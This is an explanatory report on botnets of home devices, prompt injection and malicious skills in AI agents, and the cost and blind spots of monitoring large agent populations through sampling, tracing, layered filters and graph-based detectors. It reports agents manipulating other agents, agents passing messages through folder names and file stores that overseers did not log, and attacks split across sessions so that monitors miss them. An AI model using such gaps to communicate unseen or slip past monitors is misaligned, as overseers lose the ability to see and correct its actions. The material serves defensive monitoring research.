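Mirai could infect only devices it could reach from the internet. Most home routers block connections from outside, so owners tend to assume that anything behind the router is safe. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that grew rapidly in late 2025, got around this block by entering through other devices in the same home. Krebs on Security (2026) explained the method, drawing on research by Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient.

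Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. The software that connects a home to such a service is often hidden in phone games or preinstalled on cheap TV boxes. Traffic was supposed to pass only from the home to the internet, but weak filters let customers send commands to other devices in the home. These devices included unofficial Android TV boxes and digital photo frames whose manufacturers had left on a testing tool that accepted commands without a password.

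A guest could therefore expose a household just by joining its Wi-Fi with a phone that had the wrong game on it. The phone, the TV box and the photo frame might come from three manufacturers, and an inspector who examined only the phone would not see the danger to the other two devices.

Synthient counted more than two million devices infected by Kimwolf, two-thirds of them TV boxes with no built-in security. Over 96% of the commands they received turned them into proxies for resale, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). The DDoS attacks that made Kimwolf famous were a small part of what it did. An owner whose connection was only being resold might never notice.

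The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts the largest attacks by Kimwolf and three other botnets at about 30 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs. The four botnets together had just over three million devices, about ten times as many as Mirai had then. Each device therefore probably sent several times more data than a Mirai device, so counting devices alone would understate how much the danger has grown.

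It is not certain which botnet carried out which attack. CyberScoop attributes a record attack of 29.7 terabits a second in September 2025 to Aisuru, one of the other three. Krebs concedes that he and other experts probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity. He thinks different groups ran the two botnets, while Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the same people ran both.

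Shutting down Kimwolf's control servers had little lasting effect at first. After one attempt, Brundage saw the botnet grow from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days, because the devices were still just as easy to infect. In February 2026, Unit 42 found a version that looked up its control servers' addresses on a public blockchain, where authorities cannot simply seize them as they can an ordinary web address. This version also had a backup on the anonymity network Tor.

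Closing the way in worked better. Brundage warned 11 proxy services in December 2025, and dozens eventually corrected their systems. This helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle more easily, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2 November 2026). The authorities also acted over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. On 19 March, the United States seized control servers and web addresses used by the four botnets, while Canadian and German police moved against their operators. On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom both Canada and the United States have charged over Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 21 May 2026).

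TV boxes are still being used in botnets. In late October 2026, Google and other companies dismantled XCPE, a separate botnet of more than 1.3 million boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that a manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately built the botnet and sold criminals access to it. A month later, *GreedyRat Malware Uses Android TV Boxes for Proxy Fraud* (Paganini, 2026) described another botnet that resells the boxes' internet connections and uses the boxes to imitate phones for fraud.

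XCPE weakens the case for automatic updates as a general remedy. Automatic updates protect owners from outsiders by giving the manufacturer control over every device, which does not help if the manufacturer is the attacker. Unit 42 advises organisations to treat TV boxes as untrusted and keep them on a separate network. This limits what a box can reach regardless of who installed the malware, but few households know how to set this up.

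### Appliances and the power grid

Switching two million TV boxes on or off at once would hardly disturb a national grid, because at 10 watts each they draw only 20 megawatts. Two million air conditioners that use a kilowatt each draw 2 gigawatts, as much as two large power stations produce, and a sudden change on that scale can shift the grid's frequency and overload its power lines.

In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University simulated attackers who switch many such appliances at once. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% increase in demand set off a chain of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. That increase would take about 210,000 air conditioners, far fewer than the number of devices in Kimwolf.

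Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that a grid's protective equipment would contain most of the damage. They simulated a large North American grid and modelled in detail how this equipment reacts as lines begin to fail. Some attacks split the grid into separate parts or made automatic systems disconnect some customers, but these disconnections kept power on for the rest. The grid withstood a wide range of attacks without a complete blackout.

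The reply is convincing about the most extreme outcome, although some customers would still lose power. Both studies simulate particular grids, and protection that works in one may be weaker in another. A protective rule can also create a danger, as happened when German inverters were set to cut off at 50.2 hertz.

CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that Kimwolf had not attacked critical infrastructure. An attacker who wanted to do so might not need a botnet. One American company manages thermostats that control 9 gigawatts, more than 40 times the load in the Polish example. Taking over the company's central software would be much harder than guessing a camera's password, but an attacker who succeeded would not need hundreds of thousands of separate break-ins.

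### What agents add

Someone who hijacks an ordinary camera gets a little computing power, an internet connection and a view of the room. Hijacking an agent may also give them its owner's email login, payment card and calendar, which the agent needs to do its work. A single agent can therefore be worth attacking, unlike a single camera, and a flaw shared by a million agents is worth far more to an attacker than one shared by a million cameras.

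Agents also give attackers more ways in. An agent that reads email accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and its language model receives that text together with the owner's instructions. The model cannot always tell which instructions it should follow, so an attacker can email it instructions of their own, an attack called prompt injection. Closing network connections and changing passwords will not prevent this, because the attacker's text arrives through a channel the agent is supposed to read.

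Attackers can also get in through add-ons. OpenClaw, the program behind the agents on Moltbook, lets owners add "skills" that give an agent new abilities and access to other services. Anyone can publish a skill in the public collection ClawHub. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of OpenClaw skills, examined 2,556 of them and judged 49 likely to be malicious. One collected full credit card details and made purchases without asking. Others stole the keys to cryptocurrency wallets or used many accounts to manipulate votes on social media, and one planted an attacker's text in the agent's memory.

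That is 1.9% of the skills, so an owner who installed ten at random would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The real risk could be much lower or higher, because owners do not choose at random and a single popular skill may have more users than hundreds of obscure ones. The audit's breakdown by type of attack is also hard to interpret. It reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must have been calculated from a different total.

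In early 2026, the security company Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone read and change Moltbook's entire database, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. The database contained private messages between agents, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which agents use to prove who they are. The developer quickly fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it.

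The ability to change the database was probably more dangerous than the leak. Someone with a stolen token could have posted as the agent it belonged to, and someone who could edit the database could have altered posts that thousands of agents would then read. On a human forum, such a leak mostly harms people's privacy, but on Moltbook it could also have let an attacker put text in front of agents with access to their owners' computers. Wiz's findings, as SecurityWeek reports them, include no sign that anyone did this.

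### Why the counts differ

Published figures for hijacked devices and exposed agents often disagree because they measure different things. Antonakakis and colleagues saw signs of Mirai from 55.4 million internet addresses over seven months, but no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at once. Internet providers regularly give homes new addresses, so one camera can appear under dozens. To avoid most of this repetition, the researchers counted the devices that were searching for victims at the start of each hour.

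The same problem affects Kimwolf. The Chinese security company XLab saw 2.7 million addresses but estimated at least 1.8 million devices. Counting only the devices online at a given moment would give too low a figure, because people in different time zones switch off their TV boxes at different hours. US prosecutors give a more cautious figure of "over a million devices" in a statement reprinted by Alaska Native News. Other figures measure how widely a botnet has spread rather than how large it is. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 20 January that nearly a quarter of the security company Infoblox's customers had looked up a web address linked to Kimwolf since October. A company with thousands of employees would be included even if the only lookup came from one guest's phone.

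It is even less clear what to count with agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. Registering is easy, so many of these agents may never have done anything. Overseers should count active agents to learn how many programs could act, and owners to learn how many people they may need to warn.

Security companies that scan the internet for exposed OpenClaw installations can reach very different totals because they count different things. One scan may count every address that responds like OpenClaw, another only those that accept commands without a password, and a third only those that run a version with a known flaw. The totals also change from week to week as owners install, update and remove the program. The scans also miss agents that are shielded by a home router but read email from strangers, so the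 number of exposed installations is a poor measure of the risk of prompt injection.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A planted instruction can spread by itself if it also makes the agent pass the text on, such as in a message, a shared file, or notes it will reread later. As with any other fault, the number of affected agents can keep growing only if each one affects more than one other on average. Transmission ends when an agent cannot write to others, when the others do not read the text, or when they treat it as information rather than a command.

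In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that interacted in pairs. The agents all ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, so they shared the same weakness. A single manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to corrupt almost all of them. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari found that malicious text could spread in a similar way through groups of agents that worked together, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

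Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. The image in *Agent Smith* was also tailored to one model. The results show that self-spreading instructions are possible, but an overseer cannot infer from them how quickly one would spread among agents in late 2026, or whether it would spread at all in a building with several different models.

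Evidence from real agents is more recent but less complete. The security company Permiso found agents on Moltbook that tried to manipulate others, some on their owners' instructions. They urged other agents to delete their accounts, promoted cryptocurrency schemes, pretended to have authority and shared text meant to defeat safety training. SecurityWeek's report does not indicate how many agents obeyed or passed the text on.

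The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident gives a better idea of how today's strong models respond to text from strangers. Agents acted on messages from agents they knew nothing about, apparently because doing so served goals they already had. Nobody had planted those messages, but an attacker could imitate them by offering help with a problem many agents share. A model might accept such help if it is useful, even if it was trained to reject obvious commands from strangers.

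Lee and Tiwari propose labelling every message from another agent so that the model can tell it apart from its owner's instructions. They found that labels worked much better when combined with other safeguards, which makes sense, because a model can still misjudge a correctly labelled message. *ClawdPwned* recommends four safeguards that do not require the model to recognise a trick. Each skill would have to list what it needs to access, and a cryptographic check would reveal whether anyone had altered the skill. A skill would get only the passwords and keys its task requires, and the owner would have to confirm each risky action.

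User confirmation is likely to be the weakest of these safeguards in a dense environment, because someone with five agents may start to approve requests without reading them. Limits on which passwords and keys an agent can access are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. An agent that can only read the temperature and switch a heat pump may still obey a planted instruction, but it has no card details to give away.

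## What it costs to watch every agent, and what sampling misses

The most direct way to find a hijacked or faulty agent is to check every action by every agent. Overseers usually give this job to a monitor, a program that reads agents' records and flags anything suspicious. A monitor can easily follow one agent, but 100,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day produce 20 million actions daily, and about 5 billion pairs of agents could affect each other.

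### False alarms and the price of reading everything

Suppose agents take about 20 million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 20,000 false alerts a day. If 20 of the day's actions are harmful and the monitor catches 19 of them, about one alert in 1,050 is real. At three minutes an alert, checking them all takes about 1,000 hours, which would require about 167 people each reviewing for six hours a day.

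This is a good monitor by most standards, and it fails only because harmful actions are so rare. For half of its alerts to be real, it could raise no more than 19 false alerts a day, or about one per million actions. Researchers usually test monitors at much higher false-alert rates. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared how much 17 monitors caught while flagging up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If each of the 100,000 agents produced one transcript a day, a 10% rate would produce about 10,000 false alerts a day.

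Automatic reading is cheap by comparison. *StepShield* (2026) puts the cost of having a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge one step of an agent's work at $0.0003. For 20 million actions a day, this comes to $6,000 a day, or six cents per agent. Over five years, that is about $110 per agent, slightly more than a $100 smart speaker. A company might pay that for an agent that handles its accounts, but the maker of a cheap thermostat probably would not.

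The price also depends on the monitor judging each action alone. If it rereads the agent's day so far at every step, it reads 20,100 actions instead of 200, and the cost rises about a hundredfold. Comparing every pair of agents once a day, at the same $0.0003 per comparison, would cost $1.5 million daily.

### What a random sample leaves out

An overseer can cut these costs by watching a random 1% of the agents. This works well for measuring common behaviour, such as how often agents repeat failed requests, but poorly for detecting groups acting together. If 50 agents are acting together, the sample has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about a 9% chance of including at least two. The chance of including both members of a given pair is 1 in 10,000, and raising it to one half would require watching 71% of all agents.

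Checking one agent in a group may not reveal the harm, because that agent's record can look harmless. Anderson cites GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that used Anthropic's models, in which the company's monitoring failed because the attackers had split harmful tasks among several agents.

Sampling actions instead of agents has a similar weakness. If 20 harmful actions occur each day, a 1% sample of all actions includes at least one of them on only about 18% of days. Most of the sample will be repetition. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in a test system for selling train tickets, the most common 24.3% of paths through the software accounted for 82.3% of the records.

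### Following whole chains of actions

Companies that run large online services have dealt with this problem for years, and their main tool is distributed tracing, which links everything that different machines do for one request. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google does it. The first program to handle a request gives it a random number, and every program that does part of the work passes this number on. Each program also records when its step started and ended, and which earlier step caused it. Software later collects the records with the same number and rebuilds the chain of steps, called a trace.

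In the apartment block, an order for milk would get a number when the purchasing agent placed it. The courier's agent, the messaging agent and the lock agent would each attach that number to their own records. An overseer could then see that the street door opened because of the milk order.

The shared number also lets the machines sample whole chains. Each machine uses the same calculation to convert the number into a value between 0 and 1, and keeps its record only if the value is below, say, 0.01. The machines all keep or drop the same chains this way, without having to communicate. If each machine instead chose records independently at random, keeping 1%, all four steps of the milk order would be kept only once in 100 million times.

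Tracing every request slowed Google's web search by 16.3%, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. Sigelman and colleagues considered the lower rate sufficient for busy services, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. That assumption is reasonable for slow software, but an attacker may need to act only once, and sampling could miss it.

Operators can choose more carefully by waiting until a chain has finished and keeping its trace only if it was unusual. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods keep over 80% of abnormal traces but mostly less than 1% of normal ones, which leaves engineers with few normal traces to compare a fault with. At Alibaba, which combined this method with random sampling, about 27% of engineers' searches for a trace found nothing, according to *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).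 Waiting for a chain to finish also means that nobody can interrupt it.

Wu and colleagues propose keeping part of every trace instead. Their method cut data volume by 81.2% in two test systems while keeping 98.1% of the faulty steps. It analyzes the source code to find steps that always occur together, then stores one and infers the rest. An agent that plans its own steps doesn't follow a fixed order, so the method would probably reduce the data much less.

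Tracing tools for agents already exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a system that puts the tracing number inside the messages agents send each other. *ClawTrace* (2026) presents a plug-in for OpenClaw that links each helper agent to the action that started it, because general-purpose tools record each helper agent as a separate trace.

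Both rely on agents using the official channels. An agent that finds a note in a booking calendar, or a request written as a folder name, gets no tracing number, so the records show two unrelated chains even though one caused the other. A file store could restore the link by logging which chain wrote each entry and which chain later read it, but the operator would first have to suspect that agents were passing messages through the store. OpenAI's agents used their file store as a message board for weeks before staff understood what was happening.

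### Summaries made on the device

Engineers who build networks of battery-powered sensors reduce data before it reaches the receiver, because sending a radio message usually takes far more energy than doing a calculation. Suppose 100 sensors stand in a line, with a receiver just past the last one, and each can reach only its neighbours. If every reading travels separately to the receiver, the sensors send 5,050 messages per round. If each sensor adds its own reading to the total it receives and passes on one number, they send 100.

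A building could do the same with its agents. Each agent would count its own actions by type every minute, a hub would add up the counts for the building, and a district server would add up the buildings' totals. Counts, totals and maximums can be combined exactly this way. So can averages, if each level passes on both the total and the count, but medians can't.

Such totals would show thousands of agents starting at once, but not which agents took part or who had contacted whom. Opposite changes also cancel out, so one agent could double its purchases unnoticed while another halved its own. A hijacked device can also report a false count.

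Huang and colleagues developed a way to keep more detail, which Alibaba has used in its live systems. Software on each machine splits a record into a recurring pattern and the details that vary. It sends the pattern once, notes which requests matched it, and sends the details for only a small selection of requests. This recorded every request while cutting storage to 2.7% and network traffic to 4.2% of the usual amount.

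Records of agents would be harder to compress. *Agent System Operations* (2026) explains that calls between ordinary services mostly have a fixed form, whereas a useful record of an agent has to include the text it read and wrote at each step. The pattern might preserve a messaging agent's request that the lock agent open the street door, but the reason it gave would be among the details, as would the planted instruction in a prompt injection attack.

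### Cheap filters before costly ones

Another way to reduce the load is to give every action a quick check and pass only the doubtful ones to models that use more compute, and finally to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the user's project. For everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. The model reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

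The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after both checks could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second check could not have lowered the share that got through, because it reviews only the actions that the first check flagged.

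A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean 80,000 false alarms a day among 20 million actions. Anthropic keeps most of them away from people by having the system tell the agent why it blocked an action and let it try another way. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also checks handoffs between agents, both when one agent delegates a task to another and when the result comes back. Without the check at delegation, the second agent's monitor would treat the task as the user's own request.

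Cheap checks can settle most cases. In *StepShield*, fixed rules settled 74.2% of steps without a language model, which would reduce the $6,000 daily bill to about $1,550. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. An operator can therefore predict the cost without knowing how many agents misbehave. The drawback is that nobody rechecks the steps that the rules pass.

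Adding a more expensive check does not always improve results enough to justify it. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), which deals with malicious software rather than agents, added a language model to review 31.1% of cases. The average cost doubled, and the slowest 5% of decisions took at least 23 seconds instead of 0.2. The overall score rose by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

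More expensive models may also add little. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models with human labels on 100 agent runs. GPT-5.4 cost $4.89 and was right 96.4% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.17 and was right 96.2% of the time. But these figures combine nine yes-or-no questions about each run, and a model can score well by correctly answering "no" to most of them, so they do not show how many failures each model missed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that can run on many household devices, raised relatively few false alarms but missed a great deal of misbehaviour.

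For a well-defined fault, a simple statistical program can do better than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a program based on word frequencies found 72% of these failures, and the best language model found 13%. Half of the program's flags were correct, far better than one in 1,050, but the fault was also far more common, occurring in about 7% of runs as estimated from these figures.

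A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it reads. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a prompt-injected run higher than a harmless one 99% of the time. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Timing was a problem for all the monitors when an attacker had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In one transcript, an agent committed to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mailed the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Most tests would give full marks to a monitor that raised the alarm at message 71, after the passwords had been sent. In the prompt injection cases, the period between the first harmful decision and the harm typically covered just two messages. A monitor that read only every tenth message to save money would read a message from a two-message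 period only one time in five.

### More attention to powerful agents

An overseer can use a fixed budget more effectively by spending more of it on agents that can do more damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 agents can spend money, unlock doors or write to a store that many others read, and the overseer can watch 2,000 agents. A random sample would include only about 20 of these 1,000. The overseer could instead watch all 1,000, along with 1,000 of the rest.

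Google applied a similar idea to quiet services, where a sampling rate of one in 1,024 might miss every important event. It set a target number of traces per unit of time, so quiet services were traced at higher rates than busy ones. The system also recorded in each trace the probability of selecting it. Analysts need this probability to estimate totals, because an agent sampled at 1% has to be counted as 100 agents, and one that is always watched as a single agent.

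This approach takes attention away from weak agents. In the example, the chance of watching a given weak agent falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of watching both members of a pair falls from one in 2,500 to one in 10,000. Yet weak agents can be dangerous together, and a ranking by individual permissions would put every home thermostat near the bottom. An overseer could therefore set a minimum sample for each widely used model, firmware version and central service, however harmless a single device seems.

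### How much people can review

The alerts that remain go to people, whose attention is limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's 2026 report, describes how "oversight saturation" sets in when agents act faster than people can check them. Reviewers come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. All of this can happen long before a serious failure gets through, so the absence of serious failures doesn't prove that the review works.

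Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic system blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

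Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But ordinary users approve 97% of such requests, so the testers' approvals were not unusual. If the district's reviewers recognised real alerts at the testers' average rate, they would act on two or three of the 19 each day.

The Gradient Institute recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more people. Few operators will like letting human attention limit how many agents they may run, but without that limit the review would be nominal. The institute also advises operators to put known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, and people should keep making a share of the decisions so that they stay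 in practice.

People may oversee agents better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users at least read the plans.

### The privacy cost of logging

A log of household agents is also a record of the household. Heating data shows when people are asleep or away, and a messaging agent's log contains their conversations. False alarms make the intrusion worse. With five agents per home, the 100,000 agents serve 20,000 homes, so 20,000 false alerts a day would have strangers looking at an average of one record per home each day.

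Google avoided the problem by having Dapper store the name of each operation but none of the data that passed through it, unless a developer chose to add some. These records help engineers find out why a search is slow, but they are less useful for overseeing agents, because a planted instruction is visible only in the text.

The usual reply is that an overseer can collect totals without collecting anyone's records. One method masks each record with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three flats used 2, 5 and 3 units of power. The first and second flats agree on a secret number, 40, which the first adds to its report and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 17, and the first and third with 25. The flats then report 67, −18 and −39. None of these figures reveals a flat's use, but they add up to 10, the correct total.

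The method fails if one flat drops out, because its secret numbers no longer cancel, so a practical system needs a backup. Someone who obtains the total for 60 flats and then for 59 of them can subtract to find the missing flat's use. Adding a little random noise to each published total prevents this. The noise hardly matters across 20,000 homes, but it may hide the pattern of use in a single building. Hiding individual reports also makes it harder to notice when a hijacked device sends an absurd one.

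The reply therefore holds for synchronisation and overload, which show up in totals, but not for a planted instruction or an agreement between two agents, which a total cannot identify. One compromise would be to keep detailed records in the home for a few days and send out only totals. If a total or a local filter showed something wrong, the overseer could ask for the records of the one chain of actions involved.

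A hijacked device might tamper with its records before anyone asks for them. As a safeguard, the device could send out a hash of each record as soon as it is made. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The overseer could then detect a changed or missing record without having read the original, but could not recover what the device had deleted. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* already includes hashes of prompts as an option.

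## Detecting group behaviour that no single agent shows

Suppose an unfamiliar agent contacts four agents in the same flat over one week. It asks the purchasing agent when the next milk delivery is due, the charging agent whether the parking bay will be free on Saturday, the heating agent what temperature it has planned for the weekend, and the messaging agent whether a courier could call on Sunday. A monitor that read each log separately would pass all four questions because each is routine, even though the answers together reveal that nobody will be at home.

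The hackers behind GTG-1002, the campaign mentioned in the previous section, relied on the same gap. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the campaign targeted thirty victims and that Anthropic later identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this continuously. A language model first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Software then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with the most similar earlier requests from any account. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

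Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding split-up hacking exercises among ordinary conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87% of the exercises and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service would have far more harmless traffic than these tests did.

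This approach also works only if the pieces of a project resemble one another. The questions about milk, parking, heating and a courier might end up in four different files. They are linked by who asked and which flat the answers concern, so an overseer would have to look at contacts as well as content.

### Interaction graphs

An interaction graph records agents as points and their messages or shared actions as links between them. In the example, it would show a newcomer linked to four agents in one flat, which is unusual even if every message is polite.

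*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that builds a graph from event traces, the logs that agent software already produces. The graph's points are agents and tools, and its links are messages and tool calls, each recorded with its time and content. Before the agents start work, the monitor maps every permitted connection. A language model then proposes which sequences of steps would be normal and which would suggest an attack, and security staff correct its proposals.

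While the agents run, SentinelAgent checks the graph at three levels. At each point, it checks whether the agent or tool is keeping to its role and permissions. At each link, it uses a language model to look for planted instructions in the message. It also compares whole paths with its library of risky sequences. If a path matches, SentinelAgent checks every point and link along it more strictly, and if it finds nothing wrong, a person decides.

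One of the two case studies shows that a path's shape is not enough to identify an attack. He and colleagues sent an email assistant a message that got its replying agent to forward text to a third party. Ordinary automatic replies passed through the same agents in the same order, so the monitor had to rely on the messages' content and the recipient's address. It detected the attacks in both case studies, but the researchers had designed those attacks themselves, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. The library is also limited to paths that somebody thought of.

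Skynet, a detector from September 2026, does without a list of attacks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, make each step of a job a point, so one agent can appear many times, and use links to show the order of steps, delegation and the flow of data. Two neural networks turn the graph into a list of numbers, one from what each step did and the other from the graph's shape. The networks learn only from harmless runs and from copies that the researchers altered slightly, for example by adding too many retries. Skynet then sorts the harmless runs into 150 typical patterns and scores each new run by its distance from the nearest:

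S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

Here G is the new run's graph, z(G) is its list of numbers, and c_k is the centre of pattern k. Skynet learned from harmless runs, and it raises an alarm if the new run scores higher than about 99% of them.

Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 harmless runs, then tested it on another 562 harmless runs and 808 runs with attacks or failures. It caught 89.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones (0.89%). Its lowest detection rates were 74% for instructions planted in material the agent retrieved and 76%, in the largest collection, for failures that arose without an attacker. In speed tests on graphs with 12 to 121 points, it scored each graph in less than a tenth of a second on average.

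If 100,000 agents each did one job a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.89% would produce about 890 false alerts. With 20 harmful jobs among them, about one alert in 50 would be real. This is much better than the one in 1,050 calculated for a monitor of single actions, but it may be optimistic. The harmless and harmful runs came from different datasets, so Skynet may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. An older general-purpose graph detector caught 86.9% of the same harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, which would be consistent with the two groups being easy to separate. A second training run of Skynet on the same data caught 94.8%, so a five-point difference between detectors may mean little.

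*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoided the dataset problem by taking correct and faulty actions from the same runs. Teams of agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, and a program checked every action against a known answer. The researchers tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. They measured how often a method gave a wrong action a higher suspicion score than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Graph methods trained only on correct actions scored between 0.42 and 0.70. The best method, a statistical program trained on labelled mistakes, scored 0.88, but few building managers will have thousands of labelled mistakes.

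These scores are for single actions, so they are not directly comparable with Skynet's results for whole runs. But they suggest that unusual behaviour is much harder to spot when good and bad records come from the same place. Most methods were also slightly worse at spotting the first error in a chain than similar errors that stood alone, and better at spotting errors in the middle. A detector of this kind may therefore detect a cascade only after it has begun to spread.

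A graph may add nothing when a model can read the whole record. In *EAIR* (2026), which studies interaction risks among companies' agents, an auditing model looked for 44 planted risks. It found all 44 whether it had a fully labelled graph, a bare graph or no graph. A graph could not improve on a perfect score, so the result is weak evidence about a building with 300 agents, where no model could read everything at once.

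In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest monitoring larger populations for clusters of agents that stay closely linked over time, and for circular payments or price-fixing among supposedly independent sellers. The paper proposes this without testing it. An ordinary team that works well together would also form a stable cluster, so someone would have to find out what each cluster was doing. A cluster that communicates through something nobody logs, as agents at OpenAI did with folder names, may not appear in the graph.

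### Information that only the group carries

Another test needs no record of messages, only of what each agent did over time. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The score is

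S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

V_t is the state of the whole group at time t, and X_k,t is what agent k did at that time. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's behaviour predicts that next state on its own. A positive score means the group's state carries information about the future that its members' separate behaviour does not.

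Suppose two heating agents each run on about half of all days, apparently at random, but their choices match every other day and differ on the days between. An observer who knows whether they matched today can predict with certainty whether they will match tomorrow, which is worth one bit. The observer can learn nothing about tomorrow from either agent's record alone, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

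Now suppose ten agents all run one day and all stop the next. The group's state again predicts its next state perfectly, but so does each agent's state, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The test detects agents that complement each other but can completely miss agents that act identically.

Riedl tested a method for detecting group behaviour on 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. If they all corrected in the same way, the total overshot the target, so groups did better when some agents changed their numbers and others held back.

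About 3.5% of the groups had a score that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. That is no more than chance alone would predict, so a single group's score was no evidence of coordination. The evidence was very strong when Riedl pooled all the groups, because pooling can reveal a shift too slight to see in any one of them. An overseer with one building does not have 600 groups to pool, but records from many similar buildings might work instead.

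The test could still detect differences that win rates did not show. Riedl gave some groups only the rules, gave others a personality for each agent, and gave a third set both personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. All three sets won about equally often. But after Riedl allowed for trends over time, the behaviour of three agents together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third set.

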